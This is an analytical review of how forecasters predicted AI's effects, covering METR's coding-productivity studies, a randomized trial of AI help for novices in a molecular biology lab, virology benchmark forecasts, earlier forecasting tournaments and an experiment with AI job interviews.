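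The gap between speed and value arises partly because people change what they do once AI speeds up some of their tasks. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The old day's work now takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. If the engineer uses the spare time to write four more pull requests, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is somewhere between the two, and is 41% if value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Someone who thinks about how long today's work would have taken without AI will therefore tend to overstate how much more value they are producing.

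Other researchers have used records of finished code, which are plentiful but hard to convert into estimates of uplift. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The number of commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. The gains were much smaller at later stages of turning code into finished software.

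Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A standard economic model gives a researcher's uplift U as:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is about 2.8, even if AI helps only with code. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the model and its conclusion.

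METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also not directly comparable with the time savings that developers forecast, because it concerns the progress of models, which depends on computing power as well as on people.

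METR's list of research notes includes no new trial of developers with and without AI between March and mid-November 2026. At the end of November, METR published a pilot of the fixed-task design, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so people who expect large gains from it had less reason to stay away. But without that comparison, the pilot measures the advantage of one model over another rather than the uplift from using AI.

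## Predictions of how much AI would help novices in a biology laboratory

Active Site's laboratory trial avoided the selection problem that made METR's second coding trial hard to interpret. All 153 novices had the same tasks, so nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI, and the researchers counted dropouts as failures. AI did not detectably improve the novices' chances of completing the three core tasks, whereas the median forecasts implied that it would more than double them. The forecasters also expected novices to do better without AI than they actually did. Whether the trial contradicts their view of AI's effect depends on whether one measures that effect as a ratio or a difference.

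### What the novices had to do

The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates and half were in biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of practice with the main laboratory methods. Hong and colleagues gave them an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, so the novices had to find a method and choose their materials themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. Because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, success did not mean that someone could have made a virus alone.

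Participants in the AI arm could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the usual safety filters switched off. For the control arm, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that arm admitted using AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. The staff who judged the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

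Participants in both arms had ordinary internet access, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The trial therefore measured how much AI adds to videos, textbooks and search engines. AI would probably have helped more for people who had none of these.

### What the trial found

Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, for a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). The AI arm's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

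The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI. Here are the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with the risk ratios from the paper by Hong and colleagues:

| | Control arm | AI arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
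| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded at this task, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less trustworthy than it looks because AI may have influenced who kept attending, which would make the remaining groups no longer comparable, and because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

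A forecaster who knew the success rate for every single task could still have predicted the combined rate badly. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, multiplying the three core rates would give 1.2% for the control arm and 2.0% for the AI arm. The actual rates were higher, probably because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. People also had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus.

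#### Faster progress with AI

The AI arm grew cells faster. Half of its members had succeeded after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days in the control arm. AI reduced the average time across all participants by about six days (interval one to 11 days), counting people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the trial. Hong and colleagues found no clear time saving on the other core tasks.

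They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm had a higher completion rate at 21 of the steps and a lower one only at the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps follow one another, so if more people in the AI arm start a task, more of them are likely to reach the later steps too. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

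#### The pooled estimate

Nine successes are very few to base a ratio on, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to the results of all five tasks. The model assumes that some people are more skilled than others and that AI's effects on the tasks are related but not identical, so results on the easier tasks can inform the estimate for the harder ones. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one in the raw comparison by coincidence. For completing all three core tasks, the pooled ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

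These intervals are Bayesian, so if the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the ratio lies inside. The model also gives a 78% probability that AI raises the success rate for the three core tasks, even though slightly fewer people completed them with AI. This is because the AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks.

The pooled figure uses more of the data and is probably a better estimate than 0.79. But the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had succeeded. The analysis also assumes that AI's effect on an easy task, such as measuring liquids, helps predict its effect on producing a virus. Other versions of the model gave similar overall figures but different ones for individual tasks.

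### What the forecasters predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each arm would complete all three core tasks. Parry and colleagues report the medians, shown here with the number of people each would have meant in the trial:

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% (6 people) | 16% (12 people) |
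| Virologists | 30% (23 people) | 40% (31 people) |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% (9 people) | 27% (21 people) |
| Trial result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters were therefore the most accurate group on both rates, and the virologists were the least accurate, although they know this kind of work best.

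Parry and colleagues warn that the comparison between groups is noisy because the groups are small. They tested each difference with a t-test, which shows how often a gap at least as large would appear by chance if the groups did not really differ. None of the results reaches the usual 5% threshold:

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | 30% and 10%, p = 0.179 | 40% and 20%, p = 0.065 |
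| Superforecasters against both expert groups | 8.2% and 20%, p = 0.727 | 16.2% and 40%, p = 0.239 |

The percentages in this table are medians, but a t-test compares averages. A few very high forecasts can raise a group's average a lot while hardly moving its median. This may be why the t-test gave a p-value of 0.727 even though the medians, 8.2% and 20%, are far apart.

The institute also used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new random samples from the same forecasters to see how much the medians varied. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the order is robust, which is a generous reading, since up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order.

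The forecasters' overall scores are better evidence about the virologists. The institute scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers it knew, using a rule that rewards narrow, accurate ranges. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy had been unrelated to group, there would have been about a 1.5% chance that these 15 included no virologists. However, the institute calls the top-fifth cutoff arbitrary, and it tried others.

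### Misjudging novices and misjudging AI

Comparing the forecasts for the two arms separates errors about novices from errors about AI. The median forecast for the AI arm was 27%, which was 21.8 percentage points too high. The forecast for the control arm was 5.4 points too high, so 5.4 points of the AI-arm error come from overrating novices in general. The other 16.4 points come from overrating AI, because the medians imply a gain of 15 points and the trial measured a loss of 1.4. The same calculation gives quite different results for the two groups.

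| Percentage points | Total error for the AI arm | From overrating novices | From overrating AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10.8 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| Virologists | 34.8 | 23.4 | 11.4 |
| All 77 forecasters | 21.8 | 5.4 | 16.4 |

The superforecasters were almost right about novices without AI. They predicted that 8% would succeed, which would have meant six successes, and there were five. Nearly all of their error came from overestimating how much AI would help. The virologists overestimated AI's help by only slightly more, and about two-thirds of their error came from expecting far too much of novices. Perhaps people who regularly do such work forget how hard it was to learn, though the survey did not test this. Active Site made a similar mistake when it planned the trial. Hong and colleagues write that the tasks were considerably harder for novices than expert advice and pilot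 tests had suggested.

Some of the apparent error could be chance. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, the overall forecast, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time, so the trial is only weak evidence that the forecasters as a whole overrated novices. It is very strong evidence against the virologists' forecast of 30% and against the overall forecast of 27% for the AI arm. If the true rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million.

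Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI, and there was little evidence to settle the disagreement. Two experts who agree about how much AI helps can still predict very different success rates with it if they disagree about this baseline. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in METR's note that establishing the baseline was one of the trial's main benefits.

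### Ratio or difference

The median forecasts of 27% and 12% imply a risk ratio of 2.25. The trial's data do not rule this out, since the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. But the forecasts also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which is more than twice the upper limit of 6.9 points for the difference.

| | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 points | 2.0 |
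| Virologists | 10 points | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Trial result | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pooled estimate for the core tasks | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |

The limit of 6.9 points comes from the uncertainty in each arm. By the method that Hong and colleagues used, the 95% interval for the success rate is 2.0% to 12.6% in the AI arm and 2.8% to 14.5% in the control arm. The gain would be largest if the true rate with AI were higher than observed and the true rate without it were lower. The upper limit for the AI arm is 7.4 points above its observed rate, and the lower limit for the control arm is 3.7 points below its own. Adding these two distances would exaggerate the uncertainty, because chance is unlikely to push both arms that far at once in opposite directions. The method takes the square root of the sum of their squares instead:

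upper limit = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = −1.4 + 8.3 = 6.9 points

A gain of 15 points can also be checked without this formula. A success rate cannot be below zero, so a gain of 15 points would require at least 15% of novices to succeed with AI. If the true rate were 15%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about 0.7%.

The ratio is harder to estimate because the control arm had so few successes. For example, true success rates of 4% without AI and 9% with it are compatible with the trial. Their ratio is 2.25, the same as in the forecast, but they differ by only 5 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with AI having more than doubled a very small success rate, but they almost rule out an increase from 12% to 27%.

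The median forecasts imply that AI would lead to 150 additional successes per thousand novices like those in the trial, but the upper end of the interval is about 69. The forecasts were therefore too high for the difference in success rates. The ratio of 2.25 also seems too high, since it is above the pooled estimate, but it is just inside that estimate's interval.

Hong and colleagues had also specified the difference in advance as the trial's main measure, so nobody chose this scale afterwards to make the forecasts look bad. The forecasters predicted the success rate in each arm, so the most direct test is to compare those predictions with the results. For the AI arm, the median forecasts of 16%, 27% and 40% are all above the interval's upper limit of 12.6%. For the control arm, only the virologists' median is outside the interval.

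The superforecasters' implied gain of 8 points is just above the interval's upper limit of 6.9 points for all participants, but just below the upper limit of 8.2 points for the 128 people who attended regularly. The trial is therefore evidence that the superforecasters expected too much, but not strong evidence on this measure.

#### How the virologists can be both the worst and the best

The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest off for both success rates, but they imply the most accurate ratio. Their medians were 40% with AI and 30% without, a ratio of 1.33, which is almost the same as the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks and close to the 1.42 for a typical task. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate. In percentage points, however, the superforecasters' implied gain was slightly closer to the result than the virologists'.

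The virologists' high expectations of novices help explain their low ratio. If 30% of novices succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 3.3, because at most 100% can succeed with it. At the actual rate of 6.6%, the ratio could be as high as 15. A virologist who expected AI to enable one more novice in ten to succeed would get a ratio of 1.33 from a baseline of 30%, but 2.5 from a baseline of 6.6%.

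It is also uncertain whether a typical virologist expected a ratio of 1.33. That figure is a ratio of medians, which can differ from the median of the individual ratios. Here is an invented example with three forecasters:

| | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 |
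| Third forecaster | 35% | 40% | 5 points | 1.14 |
| Median of each column | 30% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |

This group's median predicted success rates are 30% without AI and 40% with it, the same as the virologists'. The ratio of these medians is 1.33, but the median forecaster in the group expected AI to double the success rate. Similarly, the medians differ by 10 percentage points, but the median expected gain is 20 points.

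This problem applies to every implied ratio and difference in the survey, including the 2.25 and the 15 points for all forecasters. The medians for both expert groups combined were 20% and 40%, which imply a ratio of 2.0 and a gain of 20 points. Since the ratio changes so much when the biosecurity experts are included, the virologists' ratio of 1.33 is weak evidence that they understood AI's help better than the others. The forecasts of success rates do not have this problem, because the median for each arm directly summarizes people's answers.

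### Bad advice from the models

Forecasters could have overestimated AI's help by overrating either the models' advice or novices' ability to carry it out. Biologists often stress the second explanation, because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. But more than half of the control arm grew cells successfully, which depends heavily on such skill. Success rates for assembling DNA were much lower, and part of that task is a problem that a model could in principle solve without laboratory work.

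In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials for assembling DNA had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

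However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part of the task may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with a correct plan.

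The models contributed to these mistakes by often giving wrong advice, as Hong and colleagues had already noticed. In their analysis, the AI arm made its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm but was no more likely to request the right ones. People in the AI arm also came to think less of the models' help during the trial.

It is less clear whether the novices could have got more out of the models by using them differently. People who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial link, and people may have used the models more because their work was going badly. In addition, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models diagnose what had gone wrong.

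Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They conclude that repeating the trial could show more uplift, though the 2025 forecasts were about the models available then.

The forecasters expected little improvement once they knew the result. In a second survey three months after the first, 65 of them predicted how the AI arm would do if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 7% for a repeat in 2026, with the middle half of the answers between 6% and 7.5%, and 11% for 2030. These forecasts may be too low if better advice helps novices as much as the reanalysis suggests it could. In METR's note, Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger gain that a future trial might find. The original medians implied the same gain for 2025.

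## Predictions of when models would match virologists on a written test

Forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory trial, but a few months earlier a similar group had underestimated it on a written test. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when a language model would match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025.

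Survey respondents predicted when a model would match virologists on the written test, not how much uplift it would provide. Someone can therefore underestimate how well a model answers virologists' questions and still overestimate how much it helps a novice in a laboratory.

### How the test works

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) because most biology benchmarks tested textbook facts, whereas much laboratory work consists of finding out why an experiment failed. Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. The virologists SecureBio recruited averaged almost six years of research experience. Other experts reviewed every question without knowing who had written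 it, and SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. For a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions on the methods they had named as their specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those two figures cover different questions, so a fairer comparison is between o3 and each virologist on that virologist's questions. On this comparison, o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

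An average of 22.1% is surprisingly low for people working in their own specialty. The official answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio attributes the low scores to individual virologists being worse than expected at finding this consensus. A model has learned from papers, patents and online forums across the whole field, so using one is a little like asking hundreds of specialists at once. Some official answers may also be wrong, since SecureBio found a few questions on which the models consistently gave a different answer. The images don't seem to explain the test's difficulty. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on the VCT, lists the experts' score on the text-only questions as 21.1%.

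A high VCT score means that a model gives good advice when an expert has described the problem well. Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the VCT covers only single exchanges, in which the model is given the necessary information and answers once. A novice may not be able to supply that information. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and models can get a beginner to the point of needing an expert's help, and that the VCT covers the problems where people are most likely to fail without that help. But in *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) still call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

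### What the forecasters predicted

The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others had expertise in one. Most of the experts had a doctorate. The institute found them in leading molecular biology laboratories, at workshops on AI and biosecurity, and in think tanks. They were well placed to judge what a virologist can do, but the institute had not chosen them for their knowledge of AI models.

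The threshold was the top score among five teams of virologists on the VCT. The median respondent thought models would reach it after 2030. Most experts thought the other capabilities the institute asked about would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

Nobody had measured the teams' performance when the forecasters answered. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers decided to measure it because the experts had said that reaching the threshold would greatly increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic. In March 2025, a month after the survey closed, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant for a study of how a group of experts performs on the test (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already matched the top team.

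The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably reached a second threshold, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. This is weaker evidence that the forecasts were wrong, because the institute isn't certain the threshold has been reached.

### How far models had come when the survey began

By SecureBio's measurements, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about ten months before the survey began. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 75% of the virologists. The forecasters were therefore predicting how long models would take to get from somewhere above the 75th percentile of individual virologists to the level of the best of five teams. They expected this to take at least five years, but it took a few months at most.

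The forecasters could not have looked up these scores, which SecureBio published in April 2025. TIME reports that they did not know SecureBio was already testing models on the VCT. SecureBio, which wrote the test, had not itself expected to find that models had begun to overtake experts a year earlier, so it is hard to blame the forecasters for not predicting the results.

Many biologists may also have had little experience with the models. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no, though almost all expected that a model able to answer questions like those on the test would make them much more productive. These virologists were not the survey's respondents, but they were in the same profession.

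OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, about when the survey began, and reported large improvements on difficult tests of mathematics and programming. Forecasters who followed this news had a reason to expect an earlier date, although the announcement did not show how o3 would do in virology.

Much of the error therefore arose because the forecasters did not know how good the existing models were. The developers in METR's first trial similarly misjudged the tools they were already using. Forecasters who misjudge current models can make wrong predictions even if they have a sound idea of how fast AI is improving.

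### How much the wording of the threshold matters

Beating the best of five teams is much harder than beating a typical virologist. To see how much harder, suppose that someone picks five virologists at random from SecureBio's sample and asks whether a model outscores all of them. If the model outscores a share *p* of all virologists, the chance that it outscores all five is roughly *p*⁵:

| | Share of virologists outscored | Chance of outscoring all five |
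|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | just over 50% | about 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 75% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 35% |
| o3 | 94% | 73% |

A model that had just passed the median virologist would almost always have scored below the best of five virologists. Teams should be harder to beat than individuals, since their members can correct each other and the official answers are a consensus of experts. So even a forecaster who knew that models had overtaken the median virologist in early 2024 had reason to think the threshold was some way off.

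The forecasters also had to guess the top team's score. Some may have expected the team to get nearly everything right, which would explain a later date, but probably not one after 2030. The best scores that SecureBio lists rose from 33.6% in October 2024 to 43.8% in April 2025, or about 20 points a year. At that pace, models would have reached 80% in early 2027 and 100% in early 2028. Nobody had the April 2025 score at the time of the survey, and progress often slows near the top of a test. Still, to arrive at a date after 2030, forecasters would have had to underestimate the models as well as overestimate the team.

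The institute describes the threshold as matching the top team in its text, but as outperforming that team in a chart caption. If o3 only matched the team, it might not have met the stricter condition in April 2025. This could change the date by months, but the forecasts would still be wrong, because scores had just risen by ten points in half a year.

Like the experts' best guesses in the coding trial, a median date also leaves out how sure people were. All 68 people were predicting the same event, so if it came early for one unexpected reason, such as a sudden improvement in reasoning models, they would all have missed.

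Another reason not to generalise from this case is that a forecast of a date after 2030 can be proved too late if models get there early, but can't be proved too early until the 2030s. Any such forecast that has already been proved wrong must therefore have underestimated AI. Predictions of what models will score on a fixed date don't have this problem, since they can miss in either direction.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

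The institute has a longer record of such predictions from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Several of these were about progress in AI. For four of them, the institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

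| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who sensibly divides 100% among ten possible scores will give about 10% to whichever one occurs, so a low probability for the actual outcome is not always a mistake. The evidence of a mistake is that AI did better than expected on all four questions. But faster progress in language models would raise all of the scores together, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

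The tournament's forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

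The domain experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though both groups were too cautious. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, so the superforecasters do not seem to be worse forecasters in general. They expected less of AI than the experts did, which made their forecasts worse here but better for the laboratory trial, where Parry and colleagues found that everyone had expected too much.

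The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither rule, and even the median of all their forecasts did not beat the trend rule. The trend rule did well partly because many of the quantities in the tournament changed slowly. However, nobody outside SecureBio could have applied it to the VCT, because there were no published scores to draw a trend from.

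### Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025

Another group made predictions at almost the same time as the biosecurity experts and did much better. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It asked for the best scores that models would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

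| | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
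| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than the rise from 2% to 40% makes it look, because o3's announcement raised the best score to 24% while the survey was still open. The RE-Bench result comes from a test of one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI notes that other models might have scored higher. The median forecast was somewhat too low for OSWorld and far too low for Cybench.

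Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the error on Cybench, based on written explanations from a few dozen people. Some forecasters relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores because these might attract scrutiny.

SWE-Bench Verified is an exception because models scored lower than forecasters expected. Forecasters had argued that companies trained their models with this benchmark in mind and that scores tend to climb quickly towards the top once they start to rise. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is not sure why models stopped at 81%.

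The people in this survey differed from the institute's biosecurity experts in several ways. The organisers recruited them mainly through an AI newsletter and the social network X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted only one year ahead and were given the current best score on every benchmark, while the biosecurity experts had a longer, more open-ended time horizon and no scores. This comparison cannot show whether the knowledge of AI, the short horizon or the scores mattered most. The scores are the easiest of the three to provide, and a survey about the VCT that told experts "the best model now does better than 75% of virologists" might well have produced earlier dates.

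#### A confusion between scores and uplift

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025. The median forecast was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much uplift models could give in biology. It says this fits with the institute's study, which it describes as showing superforecasters and biology experts "drastically underestimating uplift".

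The VCT result does not support that description, because the institute's forecasters underestimated a model's score and nobody measured how much the model helped its users. OpenAI's rating is closer to a judgement about uplift, since a model can reach the high level by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat. But the rating is a company's assessment of its own models, not a trial result. In any case, events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so this forecast was not much of a miss.

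Anyone who counts the VCT forecast as an underestimate of uplift would wrongly conclude that it offsets the overestimates in the laboratory trial.

#### People who expected very fast progress

Forecasters who expect rapid progress can also predict it too early. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the scenario with what happened. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The estimated speedup of AI research from AI was smaller than predicted, mainly because the group has since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Like the biosecurity experts, the group misjudged the starting point, but its estimate was too high rather than too low.

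### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters may still be underestimating models after three years of surprising benchmark results. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon. A model has an 80% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert two hours. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public.

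On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, models had made more than four-fifths of the gain that the experts expected by the end of December, and the public's forecast was already too low. The other two groups' median forecasts could be right only if models hardly improved on this measure in the remaining seven months.

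The survey gave the forecasters a recent score of 1.5 hours, which was out of date before they had all answered. It was the score of the best model METR had measured by 20 April, which may not have been the best model in existence. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts on earlier questions, but here they expected faster progress. The median superforecaster predicted that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030.

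Medians can hide large disagreements, and some forecasters may be much closer to the truth than their group. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, the institute's panel gave low median forecasts, but a quarter of the superforecasters predicted that models would solve at least 60% of the hardest problems by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what they expect on others.

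## Recruiters' predictions about AI job interviews, and other forecasts that were too low

The biosecurity experts underestimated how well a model could answer test questions by itself, but nobody measured what difference the model made in practice. Recruiters at the staffing firm PSG Global Solutions also underestimated an AI that conducted job interviews by itself, and a randomized experiment measured the effects of those interviews.

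### The interview experiment

Jabarian and Henkel ran the experiment with PSG from March to June 2025. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, mostly for large American and European client companies. PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 qualified for an interview. It randomly assigned about 60% of these to an AI voice agent, 20% to a human recruiter and 20% to a choice between the two.

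The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as work history and salary expectations, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job, so the experiment only tested using AI to gather information for that decision.

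The PSG trial differs from the usual uplift trial because its AI took over part of the recruiters' work, whereas the developers in METR's trial used AI to do their own work. PSG's AI could have improved hiring without making any recruiter a better interviewer. The forecasts for it are therefore more like those about virology than those about coding speed.

Here are the results for applicants who had no choice of interviewer:

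| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

All three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small in absolute terms. The gain in offers is about one percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 points, calculated from the counts in the table.

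Job offers depended on the recruiters' judgement, and the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they might have been more lenient with those applicants. We would then expect more of the people they hired to drop out, but this did not happen. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also find that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

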